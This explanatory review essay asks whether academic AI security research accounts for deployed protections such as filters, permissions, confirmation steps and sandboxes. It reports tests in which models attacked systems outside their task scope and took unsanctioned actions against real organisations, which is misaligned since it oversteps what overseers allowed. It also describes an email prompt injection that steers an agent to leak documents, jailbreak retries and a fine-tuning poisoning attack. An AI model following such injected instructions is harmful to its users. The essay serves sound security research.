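# Does academic AI security research account for the protections in deployed systems?

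## Attacks, protections and what a minimal test measures

AI security research studies how an attacker can turn an AI system against the people who own or use it. A typical paper reports what share of a set of attacks worked against a target, usually a large language model or a program built around one. Commercial products usually surround the model with protections such as input filters and limits on what it can access, but many papers test the model without some or all of them. Critics say such tests overstate the risk. Defenders of this approach answer that a stripped-down test is the right way to show that a weakness exists, and that many systems in real use lack these protections.

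Suppose, for example, that a researcher asks a language model to summarise an email. The email contains a sentence, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the model to find a confidential document and send it to an outside address. The model has a tool for sending mail and follows the instruction, so the researcher records the attack as a success. In an email product that uses the same model, a filter scans the email first and may discard it. If the filter misses it, the model can still open only certain folders, which may not include the one holding the document. If the model does find the document, the product shows the user a draft of an email they never asked for, and sends it only if they click "send". The model is just as vulnerable as before, but the attack has to get past three more protections.

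Both halves of the example are realistic. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes how Microsoft's search index picks up hidden text in a message and makes it available to Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The waiting draft matches Copilot in Outlook, which, according to Microsoft (2025), can write an email but needs the user to approve the text and send it.

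### The vocabulary

The hidden sentence is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in content that an AI system reads and then follows against its user's interest. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types something that makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Microsoft classifies jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection and calls injections like the one in the email "indirect".

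An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The harness is the software around the model that runs those tools and enforces permissions.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what protects the target. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual academic version, which has entries for the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. The target's protections need their own entry, which is short or empty in a minimal configuration, a test setup that leaves out protections a deployment could have. Some papers leave protections out by design and others for convenience. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.

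Studies usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal in a given setup. The unit being counted varies a good deal, and a rate per attempt can be lower than a rate per attacker because attackers can try again. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant that had several defences. Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the main phase succeeded. But on the contest's data-theft task, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier working alone, and 16.6% beat all the defences at once.

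### The layers of a deployed system

The layers below appear roughly in the order an attack would meet them, though the order varies and few products have every layer. In judging each one, it helps to use Microsoft's distinction between probabilistic defences, which lower the chance that an attack works, and deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Google (2025) likewise advocates combining fixed controls with defences that depend on a model's reasoning.

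The first protections are account controls: sign-in, request limits and suspension of users who misbehave. They work against attackers who need many tries. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when the attackers knew every component, and therefore suggested cutting off anyone who submits several bad inputs. This does little against the email attack, because the attacker has no account with the victim's assistant and needs only an address to write to.

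The next protection is the input filter. A content filter is a separate classifier that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files when a user asks Google's assistant, Gemini, a question. They can block the answer or remove the malicious content. Office 365 IT Pros reported in August 2026 that Microsoft had added a similar check to its product that screens incoming mail. Malicious instructions are hard to detect because ordinary work email is also full of instructions. When Abdelnabi and colleagues re-ran their defences on emails from the main phase that had triggered the assistant's send tool, text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of them. A second language model acting as judge caught 99.4%, but cost much more to run.

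Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so even a test of the bare model normally includes them. They stop requests that are openly harmful or clearly unrelated to the task. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard injection templates succeeded against email agents only 4.58% to 8.13% of the time, and attributes this to the training and to the developer's standing instructions to the model. Attacks written specifically for email agents succeeded in 73.54% of controlled trials and hijacked all 63 real applications tested. A low success rate for a standard attack can therefore be due more to the choice of attack than to the strength of the protection.

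An output filter examines what the model has produced. In a jailbreak, it can block a dangerous answer that the model should have refused. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), its advantage against injections is that it looks for the attacker's goal in the output, so it does not matter how the instruction got in. (A RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, chatbot looks up documents before it answers.) Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's summaries and does not load external images, which could otherwise leak private data without the user clicking anything.

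Tool permissions limit what an injection can achieve, but they do not keep it out. An agent without permission to send mail cannot be used to send stolen mail, however thoroughly the attacker has manipulated the model. Likewise, the harm from the hijacked applications in the study by Wu and colleagues could extend only as far as each agent's permissions.

User confirmation requires a person to approve a model's action before it takes effect. Google gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may require it. The software can guarantee that the action waits for approval, but the protection depends on the user's attention, and each prompt makes the product a little less convenient. The contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues had no confirmation step and counted a correct call to the send tool as a success, so its setup, though comparatively well defended, lacked a protection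 that Outlook has.

A sandbox is an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. It matters most for agents that write and run code, where it can stop them from changing files outside the project or connecting to unknown servers. It would help much less in the email example, because everything worth stealing is in the mailbox the agent is supposed to read.

Finally, monitoring consists of logs and alerts. It seldom stops an attack in progress, though it may shorten it, and it lets the operator fix the vulnerability before the next attack. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, left audit logging out of its attack trials because logging supports later review and does not change what happens in a trial. An attack success rate does not measure this benefit to the operator.

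In the contest, attacks had to get past several of these layers in a row. Of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase, 362,000 reached the model's input. About 180,000 of those escaped detection. Of those, 7,200 triggered the send tool, 3,000 of them with the right recipient and content. The filters caught another 21,400 submissions that had met every other condition. They therefore stopped about seven of every eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although most of what they flagged would have failed anyway. Abdelnabi and colleagues remark that earlier benchmarks skip most of these steps.

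Adding a component does not always make a system safer. Evtimov and colleagues often traced vulnerabilities to the program logic that combined several models' outputs. When one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model acted on it.

### What "baseline" can mean

Critics of minimal tests often complain that a paper left out "baseline protections", the ordinary safeguards expected of a competent operator, such as filters, permission limits, isolation and logging. But people define the baseline differently, as what a vendor ships, what a vendor recommends, or what operators actually run.

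Vendors ship products in a default configuration, the settings that apply when the user changes nothing. Zhu and colleagues rated ten security mechanisms in 40 coding-agent harnesses as always on, on but possible to switch off, off until the user enables them, absent, or unknown. They confirmed 205 instances of these mechanisms, of which 96 were on by default and 109 were off. However, one of the ten mechanisms is auto-approve, a mode that removes confirmation prompts, so a product is safer with it off. Excluding its 30 entries, 26 of them off by default, leaves 175 protections, of which 92 are on by default and 83 are off until the user enables them.

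Microsoft's guidance to developers lists prompt sanitisation, content isolation, behavioural monitoring and policy enforcement, and advises them to assume that injection will happen and to design for containment. Operators may use far fewer protections. The chatbot platform in *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (2026) relies on defensive wording in the model's standing instructions and a single detector to protect against prompt injection, though this one example doesn't show what other platforms do.

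*AttackEval* (2026) uses "baseline" in the opposite sense. It tests an email assistant under four configurations and calls the one with no defence "baseline". A reader who sees the word in an abstract therefore cannot tell from it alone whether the target had every ordinary safeguard or none.

### Existence, prevalence and risk

An existence claim says only that an attack can work under stated conditions. One reproducible success is enough to establish it, and a product that blocks the attack does not refute it. Showing that an attack works often, or against many deployed systems, is a prevalence claim and requires evidence from the systems people use, however many times the attack succeeds on a single test bench. Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners about six well-studied attacks on machine learning and found that the conditions for all six did occur in practice, but that the research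 often gave the attacker more access than real systems allow.

Conventional computer security makes a related distinction between a vulnerability and a risk. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit to cause harm. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to exploit it and what a particular organisation stands to lose. The industry's standard severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". The US government's vulnerability database, the NVD, has a calculator that lets organisations add data about their own environment. Microsoft calls a prompt injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend, so merely following a stray instruction in a test would not qualify.

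A worked example, with invented numbers, shows how much can hang on the step from existence to prevalence. Say an attack succeeds in 60% of attempts on the bare system and in 6% on the protected one. If a share *a* of deployments is protected, the average success rate across all of them is

*a* × 6% + (1 − *a*) × 60%.

With *a* at 10%, the average is 54.6%, and the bare test result is fairly close to it. With *a* at 90%, the average is 11.4%, and the bare test overstates it about fivefold, although the existence claim is true in both cases.

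The dispute therefore depends on two measurable quantities: how well the protections work and how many deployments have them. Higher adoption can offset weaker protections. If the protections cut attack success only to 30%, the average at 90% adoption is 33%, the same as for the stronger protections at 50% adoption. Even when adoption is high, unprotected deployments can account for more than half of all successful attacks. In the case that came out at 11.4%, the unprotected tenth of deployments contributes 6 of the 11.4 points.

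The formula oversimplifies by giving a hobbyist's chatbot the same weight as a mail service with millions of users and by spreading attacks evenly across systems. A sensible attacker would look for the unprotected ones. The 6% also has to come from tests in which the attackers know about the protections, or it will be too low.

The effect of protections is easier to measure than their adoption, because a laboratory can run the same attacks with a defence on and off. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes Google doing this across products such as Gmail and Docs, but gives no success rates. Measuring adoption requires examining other people's systems. Zhu and colleagues could not settle 69 of 130 ratings for the closed-source products in their sample, and those ratings covered only what the products offer and ship by default,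 not how customers configure them.

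## The argument for minimal threat models and the objections to it

Researchers who test a bare model usually start from a point Herley makes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because it may have flaws that nobody has found yet. Vendors accept this about their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one of its most capable models, says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These researchers argue that if tests can only find weaknesses, they should test where weaknesses are easiest to find.

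### One counterexample is enough

A single working attack refutes the claim that a model always refuses a certain kind of request, even if a product adds other protections around the model. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) bases a philosophy of the field on this point. It draws on Karl Popper's work on science and Imre Lakatos's on mathematics to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents that run on the open-source software OpenClaw, also relies on the counterexample argument.

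One objection is that a counterexample matters only if somebody relies on the claim it refutes. The seller of an email assistant may have promised only that the product as a whole protects its users, not that the underlying model resists every injection. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a similar complaint about work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err. They asked anyone who studies a set of attacker rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing real case where those rules apply. Well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attacker would have to keep the change imperceptible. A common example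 in these papers was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

The rules in those papers made the attacker too weak, because a spammer writes the whole message from scratch and doesn't care whether it resembles an earlier email. An unrealistic threat model can therefore understate a danger as well as overstate it.

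Defenders of minimal threat models can reply that a counterexample is useful even when a product would have blocked the attack, because it gives critics something specific to answer. Some vendors let customers fine-tune commercial models (train them further) on their own data. Researchers found that a small set of harmful examples could undo a model's refusals, and sceptics answered that a filter on the uploaded data would catch such examples. Xie, Song and Luo (2026) therefore included that filter in the threat model for *TrojanPraise*. They built a training set that the filter did not flag as harmful, tested the attack on five open models and two commercial ones, and reached a success rate of up to 95.88%. They present this as a reason to build stronger defences. Because the data filter is the main protection in their threat model, the result is much less informative about other protections,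 such as a filter on the fine-tuned model's answers.

### Removing layers to find the cause

When an attack fails against a complete product, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter intervened or the agent lacked a permission. Testing one layer with the others switched off removes this ambiguity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on the model's hacking ability, isolated one step of a browser attack in this way. Irregular disabled the content sandbox of a common browser, and the model found a flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine and wrote an exploit that ran code inside the affected process. The report notes that with ordinary settings, this flaw alone would not give an attacker control of the whole browser.

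The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a similar test on the same model before its public release and published the test on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes it. AISI gave the model a security task inside a simulation and switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block such activity. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other systems depend on, against targets outside the task's scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

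The 29.2% is best read as an upper limit on the rate for the same model, instructions and simulation with the classifiers switched back on. Classifiers can stop a run but have no obvious way to start an attack, so restoring them should not raise the rate. The rate might be higher with other instructions or tools. It could also be lower in the public product, because the test did not measure how much OpenAI's standard safeguards would reduce it. According to AISI, preventing harm may take sandboxing and monitoring as well as those safeguards. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently, which could bias the figure in either direction.

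Testing a component in isolation can't reveal faults in how components work together, which is where Evtimov and colleagues found many of the vulnerabilities in deployed systems. A tester who removes a product's safeguards also has to contain the model by other means. In a separate AISI cyber test, agents had live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. According to OpenAI, AISI had disabled the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's underlying capability. In 10 of the 122 runs, which used several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

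### Protections that outsiders cannot see

Commercial protections are secret, differ between products and change often. A researcher who wants to include them may not know what they are, and a result against this month's filter may not hold next month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. They now combine trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. A university team can't reproduce the offline detection, because it depends on the vendor's records and staff.

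With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, there may be no vendor protections to reproduce. AISI notes that people can remove the safeguards from such a model and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. A minimal configuration therefore matches what someone seeking dangerous help from the model would use. It may not match an email assistant that a company builds on the same model, since the company has good reason to add its own filters and permission limits.

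Vendors' secrecy prevents researchers from copying a particular product, but it is a poor reason to test with no protections at all. Researchers can use a public filter as a stand-in, as Xie and colleagues did, or add a confirmation step to an agent. A stand-in may be weaker or stronger than the vendor's version, but it still shows whether the attack survives that type of protection. Secrecy also hinders attackers. If researchers treat a vendor's defences as unknowable to them but assume an attacker can get around those defences, they need to explain how the attacker found out what they were.

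### Kerckhoffs's principle and defence in depth

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if its design falls into enemy hands, so that only the key, which is easy to change, has to remain secret. Applied to AI systems, Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a tester should assume an attacker who knows which filter is in place and how it works. This supports testing with adaptive attackers, who have overcome many defences that looked strong against fixed attacks. It does not support minimal tests that remove the filter, because an enemy who knows a cipher's design still has to break the cipher.

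Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one doesn't give the attacker everything. It is a good reason to test each layer as if the others had failed, because ordinary use may never show how useful a back-up layer is. Herley compares passengers on ships with and without lifeboats, who have the same experience unless the ship sinks.

A flaw can matter even when other protections seem to cover it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought the product's other security measures made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers, but it then combined them with a hijacking of the agent itself and got past those measures about half the time. However, CAISI estimated this success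 rate by attacking the product with its protections in place, and testing the parts separately would not have produced it.

Defence in depth uses several layers because no single layer is perfect. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks, and the model follows 60% of all attacks when tested without the filter. If the two fail independently, 6% of attacks get past both. The figure is 10% if the model follows every attack that the filter misses, and zero if it refuses them all. Separate tests can't narrow that range, so the filter and model have to be tested together.

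### Early warning

Researchers can run a minimal test before a product exists or before attackers have learned a technique, which gives defenders time to prepare. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

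The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and a Windows feature that helps protect credentials was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. But AISI thought that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and it described them as showing the models' minimum capabilities. Even a perfect score in this test doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a defended company.

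Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still urged organisations to improve their defences, noting that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Leaving some protections out of a test doesn't necessarily make the target weaker than a typical system in use.

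Warnings also make security measures pile up, an effect Herley describes as a ratchet. Any newly observed or imagined attack can justify another measure, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, because the attack it guards against might still come. As a result, nobody can say which measures matter most. Herley says he used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and that even this doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one. He proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, the claim "agents need a confirmation step to be secure" becomes testable if it is restated as "when an injection reaches this agent, a confirmation step halves the number of stolen documents."

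### The case against attacks that bypass everything outside the model

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) go further in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, arguing that minimal threat models have held back the development of defences. They focus on evasion attacks, which alter an input to cause a model to make an error. An influential 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many published defences against these attacks were easy to break. It encouraged researchers to test defences against adaptive attackers with direct, unlimited access to the model.

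Eykholt and colleagues argue that this standard lets the attacker bypass any protection outside the model. Account limits and monitoring then don't count as defences, and a defence must be nearly perfect and built into the model to be worth publishing. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source toolbox for testing AI security either filter out hostile inputs or improve the model's performance on them. Meanwhile, attack papers can skip the steps before the attack, such as gaining access and learning how the target behaves.

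The critics' main example is a 2023 paper on a hospital system that looks for suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a staff member who hides one improper access among others chosen to look normal. The paper assumes that this person has full access to the detection model, which doctors and nurses would not ordinarily need. Even the version in which the attacker knows only part of the access logs assumes a lot. By the critics' estimate, 30% of a week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Anyone who could obtain the rest would probably work in IT and could bypass the detector.

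Supporters of the usual standard answer that a defence has to work against all attacks, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Eykholt and colleagues reply that this neglects the constraints attackers face in practice. A defence paper must deal with every attack its threat model allows, while an attack paper needs only one success. Adding unrealistic attacks to the threat model therefore makes attack papers easier to write and defence papers harder, without making any real system less safe. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. This imbalance fits their account, but it would also arise if most proposed defences didn't work.

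They also tested one protection outside the model. They attacked an image classifier 100 times with each of two methods, and every attack eventually succeeded. The attacks took between 7 and 72 queries on average, depending on the method and on how the classifier had been trained, and successive queries were very similar. They then added a detector that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it nearly matches one of them. Against the version of the classifier trained to resist attacks, an attacker with full knowledge of the model then succeeded in 7 of 100 trials, and one who saw only its outputs succeeded in 13. The detector raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands, the largest with more than 117,000 items.

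An attacker can adapt to this detector by sending harmless queries in between. With 35 harmless rounds between attacking ones, the fully informed attacker won 25 trials, and according to the paper, it won almost all of them with longer gaps. The attacker has to pay for the extra queries and guess how many the detector remembers, so the protection still gives the defender time. But Eykholt and colleagues concede that someone could use innocent-looking queries to train a copy of the model and then attack the copy in private. The experiment is stronger evidence that the detector makes attacks more expensive and visible than that it prevents them.

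Some of Eykholt and colleagues' other evidence supports their opponents' view. They examined four cases from a public catalogue of attacks on AI, some of them real incidents and some exercises by security researchers. In three, the targets let outsiders query the model freely by design, and the case reports did not mention any monitoring of users. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that the field has neglected ordinary security. If they are right, at least some deployed systems lacked the protections they want attack papers to take into account.

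### Repeated attempts

Both sides can appeal to repetition. A protection that cuts the success rate from 60% to 6% per attempt looks effective, but an attacker who can try 20 times, with each attempt independent of the others, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.94^20 ≈ 71%.

Twelve attempts are enough for a better than even chance of success, and repeating an attempt can take very little effort. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks in AISI's tests, and that trying again was enough to get past the refusal.

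The 71% figure depends on the strong assumption that attempts are independent. The 6% average could instead arise because 6% of targets are always vulnerable and the rest never are. Twenty attempts on one target would then succeed no more often than one. In a less extreme case, attacks succeed 12% of the time against half the targets and never against the other half. The average is still 6%, but 20 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeed only about 46% of the time. Any fixed differences between targets bring the figure below 71%. Resending an identical message to a filter that always gives the same verdict also succeeds no more often than sending it once.

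Learning has the opposite effect. If the attacker's chance of success starts at 6% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 97%.

A limit of five attempts reduces the original 71% to about 27%. If the limit applies per day, though, it only spreads the 20 attempts over four days. Bans can do more. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker banned. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

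*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at 6% and *d* at 50%, the attacker's chance of success is about 11%, however many times they try. But if they can open ten accounts, each with the same independent chance, their overall chance is back to about 70%. Eykholt and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest comparing queries across all users as well as within one account. They liken their approach to a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords.

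The lockout comparison suits jailbreaks better than the email injection, because the email's sender has no account to ban and can write to 20 different people. If each message has an independent 6% chance of success, the attacker again has a 71% chance of hijacking at least one assistant, and hijacks 1.2 on average.

### What a minimal result can support

A minimal setup is enough to show that an attack can happen if the paper states which protections were missing and others can reproduce the attack. AISI's September test supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra, with its classifiers off, sometimes attacks systems outside its task in that simulation. To show that products built on the model often do this, researchers would need to know how often it happens with the classifiers on and what share of deployments have them, and they would need evidence from real use.

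Critics who say that real systems are safe because they have filters are also making a prevalence claim, and they need the same kind of evidence, which is hard to get. Herley estimates that if an attack harms one user in a million each year, detecting a countermeasure's effect would probably require observing millions of users for several years. A lack of reported attacks on a product with far fewer users is therefore weak evidence that its protections work.

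## Audits of published papers and surveys of practitioners

Observing millions of users takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for easier ways to measure the gap between attack papers and real systems. Some record what published papers tested, and others ask practitioners how their own systems work. Three audits and one large survey are especially relevant, but none directly measured whether the target of an attack had filters, permission limits, isolation and monitoring, so their figures are only indirect evidence on whether research accounts for those protections.

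### How much of a system papers test

The closest count comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They started with the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and kept the 88 about attacking or defending machine-learning systems. Two of the researchers independently read each paper and answered twelve questions about it, then compared their answers.

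Nearly 80% of the papers tested only a model. To count as testing more, the researchers had to build at least one other component of the surrounding system, not just describe it. That component could be a step that prepared the model's input rather than a protection, so the share of papers that tested a model behind its ordinary safeguards could be well below 20%.

In more than 80% of the papers, researchers attacked models or systems they had made themselves. The rest include attacks on popular public models, such as the object detector YOLO, and on commercial products. None involved an attack on what Apruzzese and colleagues call an invisible system, which runs in the background and gives the people it monitors little or no feedback. A company's network intrusion detector is a typical example.

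The audit gives no figure for how many papers made the attacker too powerful. Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what each attacker knew and could do, but they declined to total the answers because every paper assumed a different scenario. Inconsistent vocabulary made the coding harder, since a "white-box" attacker knows the training data in some papers but not in others. Apruzzese and colleagues criticize what the field as a whole leaves out rather than the individual papers, because testing a single model is a legitimate experiment.

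They illustrate the omission with Facebook's defences against spam, which one of them knew from working at its parent company, Meta. Many papers treat a spam filter as one model that reads a post and blocks or allows it. At Facebook, that model is the last of four layers. The earlier layers check whether a script is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times, which makes it much harder to refine an attack by trial and error. The description gives no catch rates, so it doesn't show how many attacks that fool the model would be stopped by the other layers.

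### What attackers do to complete systems

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector. Most used simple visual changes, such as a restyled company name (25 pages) or a blurred logo (23).

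The paper's title refers to gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. Many academic attacks use them to find the most effective change, and computing them exactly requires access to the model's internals. Apruzzese and colleagues thought the phishers probably hadn't computed gradients, but they concede that nobody can tell for certain from the finished page. Their sample also omits any phishing page that the detector classified as legitimate with high confidence.

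*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites this finding in arguing that most defences against gradient attacks are too burdensome for what they achieve in network intrusion detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, but assumes they could follow much the same strategy by trying changes at random. If that assumption holds, gradient attacks in papers quickly find weaknesses that real attackers could find more slowly.

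Two contests show that attackers can beat detectors without seeing inside them. In 2021, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners used only 320 queries but needed two people and 42 days. The third-place team, one person, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Papers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which here would wrongly suggest that the third-place team worked harder than the winners. The contest also set no limit on submissions, so it lacked the kind of protection that Facebook puts first.

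The winning defence in a 2020 malware contest combined signatures of known malware, a machine-learning classifier and a layer designed to counter attackers who query the detector repeatedly and adapt. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. Yet the winning attackers used a simple, well-known method to get all 50 of their files past it and every other detector. As in the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the average attempt was a poor indication of what the best attackers could do.

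### Papers that assume too weak an attacker

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) appears to support critics of minimal tests. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers, published over about ten years at the same four conferences, for ten common mistakes. More than half at least partly relied on laboratory tests alone, without discussing the practical limits of those tests, and more than half had what Arp and colleagues call an inappropriate threat model.

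Arp and colleagues apply the second label, "inappropriate threat models", to papers that ignore attacks on their own systems. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review that recommends the audit to anyone designing an experiment, lists the label without explaining it, so a reader might think it means nearly the opposite, that the papers gave attackers too much power. Most of the 30 papers in the audit use machine learning for a security task such as detecting malware. Arp and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and recommend testing against an attacker with full knowledge wherever possible. If a paper follows this advice, critics may object that its attacker knows more than a real one would.

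Laboratory tests can also understate or overstate risk. Researchers who test a malware detector only on convenient data tend to overstate how well it works. The sample also includes attacks that use network traffic to guess which website someone is visiting. Researchers often test these on a small, fixed set of sites, which overstates the threat. The figure for laboratory-only evaluation combines both errors, so it can't show whether security research exaggerates risk overall.

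The coding was fairly reliable. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and their agreement before discussion was 0.832, where 1 is perfect. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt and counted the fault as absent if a paper had narrowed its claims to fit its experiment. Under that rule, a paper that attacks a bare model and claims nothing about products does not have the fault. But Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages describe the field only loosely.

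They also sent their findings to 135 of the papers' authors and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the 30 papers. Of the respondents, 92% agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is common in security papers. People sympathetic to the criticism may have been more likely to reply, but the respondents were judging a field that includes their own work.

### The newer audit of language-model papers

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, repeated the audit for research involving large language models. They covered all 72 papers they judged relevant from eight security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 38 study the security or safety of the models themselves, and the other 34 use models for tasks such as finding vulnerable code. Two of the fifteen researchers involved read each paper. Their initial agreement averaged 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement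 and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the labels are less certain than those in the earlier audit.

Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls. The table counts papers where a pitfall was present, partly present or likely.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 | Affected papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model is unclear | 62 | 0 |
| The model may have seen test data in training, or used data unavailable in practice | 47 | 10 |
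| Findings about one model are extended to others without testing | 34 | 5 |
| The model can't take in the whole input | 24 | 10 |
| The prompt is fixed for all models or too vague | 23 | 5 |
| The model may rely on patterns unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Training data from the internet is unchecked | at least 20 | 0 |
| A language model labels the data and nobody checks | 15 | 9 |
| Training data comes from other language models | at least 10 | 0 |

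Overall, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that affected them. The figure was 22% in the earlier audit, but the two audits' lists of pitfalls differ too much for this to show that disclosure has got worse.

None of the nine pitfalls is about missing protections. A jailbreak paper could pass the audit's checks on naming its model precisely, checking its labels and limiting its claims to that model without saying whether a content filter was on. The nearest pitfall, extending findings from one model to others, would apply to a paper that tests a small open-weight model and draws conclusions about the model behind a commercial product. But the audit would record only the change of model, not the absence of the product's filters. The sample ends in December 2024, so it can't cover research on the agents that companies have released since.

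### From an omission to its effect

Evertz and colleagues went beyond counting omissions and tested how much some of them could change a result. They hid a secret in a model's standing instructions, told the model to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on another. If a paper named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", the success rate could therefore differ more than threefold depending on the version, even without considering filters.

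Evertz and colleagues also studied leakage, where a model's training data includes some of the data used to test it. They judged some leakage likely in 27 of the 72 papers, although they had no direct proof. When they trained a model to find vulnerable code and deliberately added a fifth of the test data to its training data, its score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they checked seven existing models for signs of having memorised one popular test set, none could complete any of the 100 functions or 100 descriptions of code changes they tried. This doesn't prove that the models never saw the data, but Evertz and colleagues consider leakage unlikely in this case.

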